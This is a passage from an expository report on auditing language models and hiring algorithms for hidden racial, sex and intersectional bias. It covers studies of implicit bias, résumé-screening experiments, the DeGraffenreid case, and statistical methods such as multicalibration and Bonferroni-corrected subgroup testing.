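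The more important result for auditing comes from Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3, which was not trained on people's ratings, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. An auditor who asked only about African Americans would have seen a great improvement and missed the remaining bias against the dialect.

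Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, work that appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, kept the group visible and made the question indirect. GPT-4 did very well on a standard benchmark, BBQ, which asks questions such as which of two people is forgetful when the text doesn't say. It correctly answered that it had too little information 98 percent of the time. The researchers then gave it and seven other models lists of words and told them to write one of two group labels next to each. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" next to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score adds the stereotypical share for each label and subtracts 1:

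5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfectly stereotypical one. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also tested decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job. Both tests make the model choose between groups, which can turn a slight bias into a consistent pattern. High scores therefore don't necessarily mean large effects when a model rates one applicant at a time.

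Some of the strongest associations involved the words "black" and "white", which are also colours. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined this ambiguity by giving 9,232 prompts to Llama 3 70B before and after it was trained to be helpful and safe. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that black goes with, say, a revolver, while implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would score near 0 percent on the explicit prompts and near 50 percent on the implicit ones.

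| Share of answers linking black with bad things | Before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Word pairing | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Word pairing, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% |

Safety training improved the score on the explicit test but worsened it on the word pairing. Sun and colleagues examined the internal activity of a smaller version of the model and found that, after safety training, it mostly represented the two words as colours. Their explanation is that a model that doesn't represent race doesn't apply its safeguards. When they inserted internal activity from a prompt that was plainly about race, the biased share fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. One could object that pairing a colour with bad things isn't racial bias, and that seems fair for this particular test. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the same training left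 the model leaning slightly the other way when names made race obvious. A test that used only names would therefore have missed the association with the words.

Newer models give mixed results on the word-pairing test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) ran the test for 15 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning cut the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.1 but made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, a different model without built-in reasoning.

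Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, replaced the labels in BBQ items with indirect cues, such as describing a person as having wrinkles instead of as old. They tested 11 models. In the open-weight ones, bias on questions without enough information was over six times higher with these cues than with labels. One small Llama model declined to answer about a "Muslim" or a "Mohammed" but gave a stereotyped answer about someone who prays five times a day. Sex was the least affected attribute. The benchmark leaves out race because human annotators didn't agree on what any of the proposed cues for it signalled, which makes it hard to audit indirect racial bias this way.

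### From names to whole résumés

Hiring audits of language models usually signal race and sex through applicants' names, and recent models do fairly well on them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured applicants with Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

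A result like this may not hold if the prompt changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave four open models résumés with different names and instructions not to discriminate. The gaps in interview rates were less than 2 points. The researchers then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description.

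Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or sex in 63 cases, and its reasoning never mentioned either one in those cases.

Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Colleges differ in prestige and much else, so the models could have been responding to something other than race. To check, the researchers used separate data to find the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes Black from White people, and neutralised it while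 the models read the résumés. Most of the college gap disappeared, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race.

Tan and colleagues also used their Singapore résumés to test decisions in 18 models. Candidates with Chinese or Caucasian details generally did better than those with Malay or Indian details, and the order was fairly consistent across models. The gap between the best- and worst-placed groups averaged about 6 or 7 points. Some of these details might be relevant to the work, since a robotics club suggests technical interests, but the ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. In four models tested with language as the only difference, the Chinese version won most often, though none of the jobs required Chinese. This makes job relevance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a Singaporean employer might still value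 Mandarin.

The same question applies to wording. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. The estimates were 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher on average for the male versions. The researchers then tested the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive phrases, using 300 of the résumés and four of the models, each in two recruiting roles. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four of the eight combinations, while the male-coded phrases raised it in all eight. A test of names alone would therefore have found nothing in half the cases. But the phrases included "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women, and those jobs could reasonably be expected to pay differently.

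Chen and Xiao provide the main evidence against assuming that every clean result hides a bias. Their models could often identify a candidate's ethnic background from the prose, yet any effect common to the minority groups was under 0.13 points on a 100-point suitability scale. In the terms of the district example, the first bracket was large and the second was close to zero. They also showed that an audit's design can create the appearance of bias. When the models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, one comparison with Anglo candidates produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94 percent of pairs as ties. However, the candidates were so well qualified that most models shortlisted everyone, and Karvonen and Marks found that bias can depend on the employer being selective.

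Passing an audit that varies names or labels therefore shows little about how a system treats indirect signals of the same attribute. It would show more if every signal of race led to the same internal response, and the college experiment suggests that this is sometimes true. But developers train models to be careful with the labels that auditors use, so good behaviour on those labels may reflect only that training. To test the effect of dialect or hobbies, an auditor has to vary them directly. Alternatively, the auditor can compare outcomes by race or sex, which would catch the gap in the district example.

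## Can a system treat races equally and sexes equally but still disadvantage Black women?

An audit that compares outcomes by race and by sex can still miss a gap that affects only an intersectional subgroup (one defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women).

### The General Motors case

A federal court in St. Louis faced a version of this problem in 1976. Five Black women had sued General Motors over its rule that the last workers hired were the first laid off. They argued that the rule prolonged the effects of earlier discrimination, because the company had hired hardly any Black women until the 1970s. The Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), reports that the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970, then hired 17 from 1970 to 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 the plant cut its workforce from 8,561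 to 6,378 and laid off every Black woman except the janitor.

The women wanted to sue as Black women. The trial court ruled that they could allege "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". It then rejected the sex claim, partly because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act took effect. Crenshaw (1989) points out in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that those women were White. The appeals court doubted this reasoning but upheld part of the decision on other grounds, and by 1980 another appeals court had accepted that Title VII protects Black women.

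Crenshaw, a law professor, argued that courts defined sex discrimination by what happened to White women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men, so Black women had protection only where their experience matched one of the two. She compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where cars from one direction or several can cause an injury. In her account, Black women sometimes face the same treatment as White women or as Black men, and sometimes the combined effects of both. They can also face discrimination specifically as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". She added that White men who sue for reverse discrimination also combine race and sex in their claims, and that she could find no court that had rejected their claims for that reason.

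In another of her cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court would not let a Black woman represent all female employees, so she could not rely on the company's figures for women in general. The figures for Black women alone were too small to prove much, since promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have brought their share up to the expected level.

The General Motors case is less clear-cut evidence about auditing than it may seem. The company conceded that it had kept women off most assembly-line work until 1970, so a simple comparison of men and women would have revealed a large gap. An auditor would find bias harder to detect if the comparisons by race and by sex both came out equal.

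### Equal rates on both attributes

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. A population is divided equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a classifier accepts only the Black men and the White women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women or White men.

Few employers interview half their applicants, so the table below uses an overall interview rate of 10 percent. It also shows what happens when only a tenth of applicants are Black.

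| Applicants interviewed | Four equal subgroups | One applicant in ten is Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Black men | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| White women | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 450 (11.1%) |
| White men | 0 of 100 (0%) | 40 of 450 (8.9%) |
| Each race and each sex | 10% | 10% |

In both columns, the impact ratio is 1.0 for race and 1.0 for sex, yet no Black woman gets an interview. The equal-sized version looks contrived because no White man gets one either. In the more realistic pool, White men's interview rate falls only slightly. The five interviews Black women lose have to be balanced by five that White men lose, but there are nine times as many White men to share the loss.

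A model could plausibly learn such a rule. Suppose an employer used to hire Black men for its warehouse and White women for its front office, then trained one model on all those decisions. The model might give low scores to everyone who resembled neither group.

With four equal subgroups and every single-attribute rate at 10 percent, only one number is left to vary:

Black men and White women: 0.10 + d

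Black women and White men: 0.10 − d

The selection rates by race and by sex stay at 10 percent whatever d is, so they can't be used to detect it. For the impact ratio between the subgroups to be at least 0.8, d can be no more than about 0.011, which gives rates of roughly 11.1 and 8.9 percent. A high overall selection rate leaves less room for a hidden disparity. If the employer accepted 80 percent of each race and each sex, no subgroup's rate could fall below 60 percent, because the favored subgroups' rates can't exceed 100 percent.

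Kearns and colleagues also found a hidden gap in real data. Using the public Communities and Crime dataset, they trained a model to have roughly equal false-positive rates on each of 18 protected attributes separately. They then searched for groups defined by weighted combinations of the attributes and found one whose false-positive rate differed substantially from the overall rate. This proves that the problem can occur outside made-up examples, but not that it is common, since the search covered a vast number of possible groups.

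### When the effects simply add up

A gap can't hide this way if the effects of race and sex simply add up. Let r be the selection rate for White men, a the effect of being Black and b the effect of being a woman:

White men: r

Black men: r + a

White women: r + b

Black women: r + a + b

Let u be the share of women among Black applicants minus their share among White applicants. Let v be the share of Black people among women minus their share among men. Then:

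Race gap = a + bu

Sex gap = b + av

If both gaps are zero, then a = −bu and b = −av. Substituting the first equation into the second gives b = buv, or b(1 − uv) = 0. The product uv is the squared correlation between race and sex in the pool, so it is below 1 unless the two attributes coincide. When it is below 1, b must be zero. Then a = −bu is also zero, and all four subgroups have the same selection rate.

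Race and sex would coincide if, for example, every Black applicant were a woman and every White applicant a man. If a system penalized applicants for being Black and gave an equal bonus for being a woman, the two would cancel out for the Black women, and the White men would get neither. A Black man who applied later would get the penalty without the bonus.

A hidden gap therefore requires an interaction, usually a strong one, meaning that the effect of race differs between men and women. If women make up the same share of Black and White applicants, the overall race gap is an average of the gap among men and the gap among women. When rates are equal by race, that average is zero, so the system can disadvantage Black women relative to White women only if it also favours Black men over White men.

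Audits don't require exactly equal rates, though, so disparities by race and sex that are each within the limit can add up to one that exceeds it. Suppose the four subgroups are equally large, and a tool selects 11 percent of White men, 9 percent of Black men, 9 percent of White women and 7 percent of Black women. The effects of race and sex add, with no interaction. The tool selects 10 percent of White and 8 percent of Black applicants, and 10 percent of men and 8 percent of women, so it just meets the four-fifths threshold on both attributes. But the ratio of Black women's rate to White men's is 7/11, or 0.64. This resembles what Crenshaw calls double discrimination, and an auditor can miss it by checking each attribute separately against a lenient limit.

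It is much safer to infer in the other direction, from fairness across subgroups such as Black women to fairness across races and sexes. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves, for its own fairness measure, that protecting every combination of attributes also protects each attribute separately. For selection rates, this is because the rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black and White women, so it must lie between them. If every subgroup's rate is at least four-fifths of every other's, the same is true of the rates for each race and each sex.

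Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows, so Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, tried to estimate the worst subgroup gap from single-attribute results. They identified conditions under which the relationship is exact, and proved bounds that hold with high probability in other cases. Calculating these bounds requires other statistics besides the single-attribute results, which is consistent with the examples above, where the same single-attribute rates were compatible with any value of d.

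### How common are the interactions?

The best-known evidence of an interaction comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong for 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men, 12.0 percent of darker-skinned men, 7.1 percent of lighter-skinned women and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. If the effects of skin colour and sex had just added up, the error rate for darker-skinned women would have been about 19 percent, so the combination made a large difference. An audit of sex alone would still have caught the problem, because the program's error rate was 20.3 percent for all women and 5.6 percent for all men.

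Hiring experiments have produced results closer to the Kearns example. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that convert texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The researchers put names associated with Black and White men and women on the same real résumés. According to the University of Washington's summary, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024), the models favoured White-associated names in 85 percent of tests and women's names in 11 percent. Although one would expect Black women to come last based on these two figures, the models favoured Black women's names over Black men's in 67 percent of tests, and the reverse in 15 percent. They never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

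An, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest numbers in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions. They gave each résumé a name that signalled both race and sex, and had GPT-3.5 score the résumé from 0 to 100.

| Comparison | Difference in score |
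|---|---|
| Black applicants against White applicants | −0.074 |
| Women against men | +0.452 |
| Black women against White men | +0.379 |
| White women against White men | +0.223 |
| Black men against White men | −0.303 |

The race gap of −0.074 is tiny and not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. It conceals two larger gaps in opposite directions. Black men scored 0.303 points below White men, while Black women scored 0.156 points above White women (0.379 − 0.223). The average is:

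(−0.303 + 0.156) / 2 = −0.074

An auditor who compared only Black and White applicants would probably have passed the model. A comparison by sex would have shown that it favoured women, but not that Black men came last.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale. An and colleagues estimated their effect on hiring by supposing that an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants. Black women would then be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than White men, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. If the four groups were equally large, the impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be about 0.91, so the model would pass the four-fifths rule even if an auditor checked every subgroup.

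The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, reports that all five gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés under different names with copies that had no name, and found effects that varied by model, résumé and group. For a human-resources job, one Gemini model gave lower scores only to Black men. That result was exploratory and was statistically significant only before correcting for the number of comparisons.

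Studies from 2026 give less reason to expect such reversals. Keita and colleagues compared salary estimates across six racial and ethnic groups and found that all five models gave the male versions higher average estimates in every group. The size of the gap could still vary between groups, but its direction did not, so a comparison by sex alone would have detected the gap.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight models score the same résumés under names from ten groups, men and women from each of five racial or ethnic backgrounds. They compared every pair of groups. One model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, produced 29 significant differences, and the other three produced none. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. They tested whether groups differed, but not whether the effects of race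 and sex interacted, so some of the 29 differences may reflect race or sex alone.

Failing to find an interaction is also weaker evidence than failing to find a race gap in the same experiment, because an interaction is a difference between two gaps, each measured on half the data. With four equal groups, the interaction's margin of error is twice that of the overall race gap, so an auditor needs four times as many résumés to measure it as precisely.

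The 14-model audit by Gao and colleagues was large enough to look for an interaction between race and sex. It used Black and White, male and female versions of its applicants, but reported the race and sex gaps only separately. For GPT-5.4-mini, which had no significant gap on either, the published counts still limit how large an interaction could be. The audit compared 48,048 pairs of men and women, half of them Black and half White. Only the man got a callback in 1,738 pairs, and only the woman in 1,684. In the most extreme case, all the pairs that favoured the man would be Black and all those that favoured the woman would be White. Black women would then trail Black men by 7 points, and White women would lead White men by 7. Such a complete split is very unlikely, so any real interaction is probably much smaller.

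These patterns are also unstable. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, whereas An and colleagues found that it favoured women. The results may differ because one team asked for a yes or no and the other for a score. An interaction found with one prompt may be absent with another.

A reversal strong enough to hide a gap seems uncommon in recent models, although few studies have tested for it directly. When researchers did find one in hiring, it usually disadvantaged Black men. An auditor who added only a check on Black women to the usual comparisons would have missed this. Calculating all four rates takes no extra data if the auditor already has each applicant's race and sex, and New York City's audit law for hiring tools requires this kind of breakdown.

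## How many groups can one audit check?

Each attribute that an auditor adds to race and sex multiplies the number of groups, and most of the new groups are small.

### Counting the groups

Suppose an auditor records k yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an applicant is a woman, is over 40 or has a disability. There are 2^k ways to assign a value to every attribute. But the auditor may also want to check all women over 40, with or without a disability. Each attribute then has three settings (yes, no or either), which makes 3^k groups. One of those is the entire applicant pool, so 3^k − 1 are left to check.

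| Attributes | Full combinations | All groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 6,400 |
| 6 | 64 | 728 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,048 | 13,600 |

Many attributes have more than two values. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. Those four attributes alone have 2,520 possible combinations.

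### The cost of each group

The last column of the table assumes that one group has a selection rate of 10 percent and another has 8 percent, which is exactly the four-fifths threshold. For a single comparison between two equally large groups, the standard formula for the number of people needed in each is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. Testing at the 5 percent level, which means accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the true rates are equal, sets z₁ to 1.96. An 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80 percent power) sets z₂ to 0.84. The result is:

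n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

An auditor who tests 500 groups this way should expect about 25 false alarms from a perfectly fair system. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent false-alarm chance per test by the number of tests, reducing it to 0.01 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 500 × 0.01 percent = 5 percent.

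The stricter test raises z₁ to 3.89 and the number of people needed to about 9,200 per group. If the auditor still tests only 3,200 per group, the chance of detecting the gap falls from 80 percent to about 14 percent.

Checking 59,048 groups instead of 500 raises the number of people needed in each group only from 9,200 to 13,600, so correcting for the number of groups is a smaller problem than finding enough people. With six attributes and 64 equally common combinations, the auditor would need about 600,000 applicants, or roughly half that if each combination is compared with everyone else. Real combinations are far from equally common, and few employers have nearly that many applicants.

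Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated that when a system rejects 90 percent of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before an auditor can call it disadvantaged at the 5 percent level. The chance of 35 rejections in a row is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5 percent, which is the limit for one side of a two-sided test. With a Bonferroni correction for 500 groups, the group would need about 94 rejections in a row.

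Auditors therefore tend to leave small groups out, or to report gaps that may be noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called the significant excess, which counts only the part of a gap that exceeds the margin of error. If a group trails everyone else by 5 points, the excess is 1 point when the margin of error is 4 points, and zero when the margin is 7. A tiny group will nearly always score zero, however the system treats it, so an audit report should list it as untested rather than fair.

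### Auditing as a prediction problem

With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are about 200 trillion groups, too many to test one by one even with unlimited data. Kearns and colleagues asked how hard it is to find an unfairly treated group without going through the whole list. They measure unfairness to a group as:

(group's share of the population) × (gap between its selection rate and the overall rate)

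An audit searches a class of groups, such as all combinations of the recorded attributes, for one where this product exceeds a chosen limit. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is computationally equivalent to the problem of weak agnostic learning.

In that problem, an algorithm receives labelled examples and a class of rules for predicting the labels. "Agnostic" means nobody assumes any of the rules fits well. "Weak" means the algorithm only has to do slightly better than a coin flip. If some rule in the class has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the algorithm must find one with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ can be smaller than ε but must be above zero.

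The two problems match because unequal treatment makes a system's decisions partly predictable from protected attributes. Suppose a system selects half of all applicants but only 30 percent of older women, who make up a tenth of the pool. Their share times their gap is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The auditor now labels every applicant with the system's decision and tries to guess it from age and sex alone, predicting rejection for older women and selection for everyone else. The system must select 52.2 percent of the others to reach half overall, so the share of correct guesses is:

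0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.522 = 0.54

This is better than a coin flip by 0.04, twice the product. The same relationship holds for any group when the system selects half of all applicants, which is the case the theorem covers:

accuracy = 1/2 + 2 × share × gap

Conversely, if a rule in the class predicts the decisions better than chance, the people it marks for rejection form a group with a below-average selection rate. An algorithm that solves either problem can therefore solve the other. For the classifier that accepts only Black men and White women, predicting rejection only for Black women is right 75 percent of the time.

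Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Because auditing is equivalent to it, there are populations for which no algorithm can be sure of finding the unfairly treated group in a reasonable time. One source of difficulty is that a gap can appear for a combination of attributes, as with race and sex, without appearing for any of them alone, so a search can't always find the group by checking one attribute at a time.

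The outlook is better in practice, because methods such as logistic regression and neural networks routinely predict well on problems that are intractable in the worst case. The equivalence holds for each population separately, so if one of these methods can predict a system's decisions on a particular dataset, it can also find the unfairly treated group there. But if it finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the system is fair or the method failed.

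Kearns and colleagues' measure also keeps the need for data manageable. To estimate it for all 2^d combinations of d attributes, an auditor needs a sample that grows only in proportion to d, because the measure gives small groups little weight. If a system selects 10 percent of people overall and nobody from a group that makes up 1 percent of the pool, that group's score is its share of the pool times its gap from the average, or 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. A group that makes up half the pool gets the same score if its selection rate is only 0.2 percentage points below the average. Ferrara and colleagues cite the objection that this weighting may leave small groups unprotected even from severe unfairness.

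### Training against an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also turned their audit into a way of training fairer models. They set up a game between two algorithms, a Learner and an Auditor. In the version they tested:

1. The Learner fits a model that makes few errors.
2. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest violation and adds a penalty for it.
3. The Learner fits a new model that balances errors against the average of the penalties so far.
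4. The Auditor searches again, this time auditing the average of all the Learner's models.

The result is a random mixture of all these models. A slower version provably gets close to the best possible trade-off in a polynomial number of steps if both players can solve their learning problems. The tested version has a guarantee only in the limit.

The experiment used the Communities and Crime data, which cover 1,994 US communities. The Learner used 122 features to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime, and the Auditor searched for groups using 18 features, mostly about race. Most runs settled within about 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from a 12 percent error rate with an unfairness score of 0.025 to a 21 percent error rate with no unfairness that the Auditor could find. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong 30 percent of the time, so removing the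 detectable unfairness halved the model's advantage over that rule.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) argues that groups defined by weighted sums of features, like the Auditor's, are much harder to interpret than groups defined by plain combinations of attributes. For example, an employer can act more easily on a finding about older women than on one about people whose weighted total exceeds 0.7.

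### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) develops a related guarantee for systems that predict probabilities. Ordinary calibration for a group still allows discrimination within the group. If 30 percent of a community would repay a loan, a lender can give every member a score of 0.3. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but members who are good risks have no chance of a loan.

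Multicalibration requires approximate calibration in every sufficiently large group within a chosen class, such as all groups defined by some combination of four attributes. If one of those combinations identifies the good credit risks in the community, their scores must approximately match their true repayment rate.

The algorithm corrects an existing set of predictions. It searches for a group whose predictions are wrong at a particular score, such as people over 50 with a current certificate who score 0.6 but succeed 75 percent of the time. It moves their scores towards 0.75, then searches for the next error. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall, so the process must end. For the same reason, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, unlike many other fairness requirements. Finding the next error is again as hard as weak agnostic learning.

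This guarantee concerns accuracy, so it doesn't ensure equal selection rates. It also covers only the chosen prediction target. The health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have been multicalibrated for cost and still have underestimated how sick Black patients were.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled how much data multicalibration needs, apart from logarithmic factors. To get the calibration error below ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε³ examples when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. The number of groups affects the amount of data needed only through its logarithm, and for a short, fixed list of groups, on the order of 1/ε² examples are enough.

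### Valid results for many groups at once

The Bonferroni correction is often stricter than necessary because it ignores overlap between groups. If a sample happens to include women with unusually bad outcomes, it probably includes older women with unusually bad outcomes too, so the two tests tend to go wrong together. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2024) account for this with the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one.

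In each simulated sample, the method recalculates the gap for every group and records the largest deviation from the original estimates. The 95th percentile of these maximum deviations gives a margin of error that holds for all groups at once. Estimates for small groups fluctuate so much that they would dominate the maximum, so the method scales each deviation by group size. An early form of this scaling gave useful bounds only for the largest groups, and much of the paper is about improving it.

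A demonstration of the method used artificial data and prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The audit covered 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input variable. With 95 percent confidence, the intervals contained the true value at least 83.0 percent of the time in every range of width 2, and at least 80.2 percent in every range of width 1. The narrower ranges contain fewer data points, so the guarantee for them is weaker.

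Cherian and Candès set a stricter standard for certifying a group as fairly treated than for flagging one, because a wrong certificate does more harm than a false alarm. They require a 95 percent probability that all certificates are correct. For flags, they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They tested 58 groups based on race, sex and age for false-positive rates more than 5 points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10 percent.

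When there are too many groups to list, an auditor can use a search method such as conditional bias scan, which Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) introduced in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*. The auditor picks a protected class, such as women, and a fairness measure. The method estimates what each woman's result would be if the system treated her like comparable men, then searches for the subgroup of women whose actual results differ most from those estimates.

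The search chooses the best subset of values for one attribute at a time. With 20 countries, there are over a million possible subsets, but a property of the score lets the search find the best one by evaluating only 20. It cycles through the attributes until the score stops improving, then restarts from random points because the first result may not be the best overall.

The worst-looking subgroup out of millions will look bad even if the system is fair. Conditional bias scan therefore compares that subgroup's score with the highest scores the same search finds when there is no real bias. In simulations based on COMPAS data, it located planted biases more accurately than Kearns and colleagues' auditor. But the planted biases affected groups defined by particular values of two attributes, which is the kind of group conditional bias scan searches for.

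### Saving queries

Auditors of language models can write test résumés, so they don't have to wait for enough older disabled applicants. They are limited instead by how many queries they can afford or the provider allows. Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that directly sampling each of k separate groups takes on the order of k/ε² queries for an error of ε. With 64 groups and an error of 2 percentage points, this is about 160,000 queries, ignoring a constant factor.

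They propose a different kind of query, which contains one person from each group and returns only the differences between the model's decisions. The number of these queries grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the error doubles this bound instead of quadrupling it. However, the bound also grows with the complexity of the models under consideration, so it could be very large for a language model. Each query also involves k people.

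*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that saves queries by choosing which texts to query. It measures the gap between groups in how well the audited model ranks positive examples above negative ones. The method fits two smaller models to the answers received so far, one with the largest gap those answers allow and one with the smallest. It then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most.

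| System audited | Target error | Queries with this method | Queries with equal sampling of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector with a planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

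The savings are much smaller for the commercial model, and at the looser target they are modest. The method also estimates the gap for one pair of groups at a time, so an auditor with hundreds of groups would have to repeat it, although some answers might be reusable.

In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues consider several auditors who each check a different attribute of the same system and reuse one another's answers. Everyone in an audit for sex bias also has an age, so the system's answers can also be used to audit for age bias. On three datasets, two auditors who shared their answers reduced their average error by 17.4 to 24.6 percent. Doubling the sample would reduce it by about 29 percent, so the shared answers were nearly as useful as new ones.

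Planning the queries together can make audits less accurate. With five auditors there are 32 combinations of attributes, and an equal split gives each combination 1/32 of the queries. Large combinations then get too few queries for their size, which makes the overall estimates for each attribute worse. On US census data, planning together already did worse with five auditors than with fewer, while sharing answers afterwards kept helping. An equal split would make more sense for auditing the combinations themselves, which de Vos and colleagues left for later work. Their theory also assumes that the attributes are independent.

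### Unrecorded attributes

All these methods can check only groups that the recorded data can define. Kearns and colleagues define groups by protected attributes alone. Multicalibration can use any recorded feature, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that the available features may be too limited to identify a group's qualified members, in which case the guarantee means little.

Suppose an auditor records sex, minority status and whether each applicant is over 40, and correctly certifies all 26 groups. Adding disability would raise the number of groups to 80. The certificate doesn't cover the 54 new groups, and recording the same three attributes for more applicants won't change that. A bias against disabled applicants would affect the 26 results only if those applicants were concentrated in some of the recorded groups.

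## Does a clean result for one attribute say anything about another?

If two attributes are unrelated in the applicant pool, equal selection rates on one are compatible with any gap on the other.

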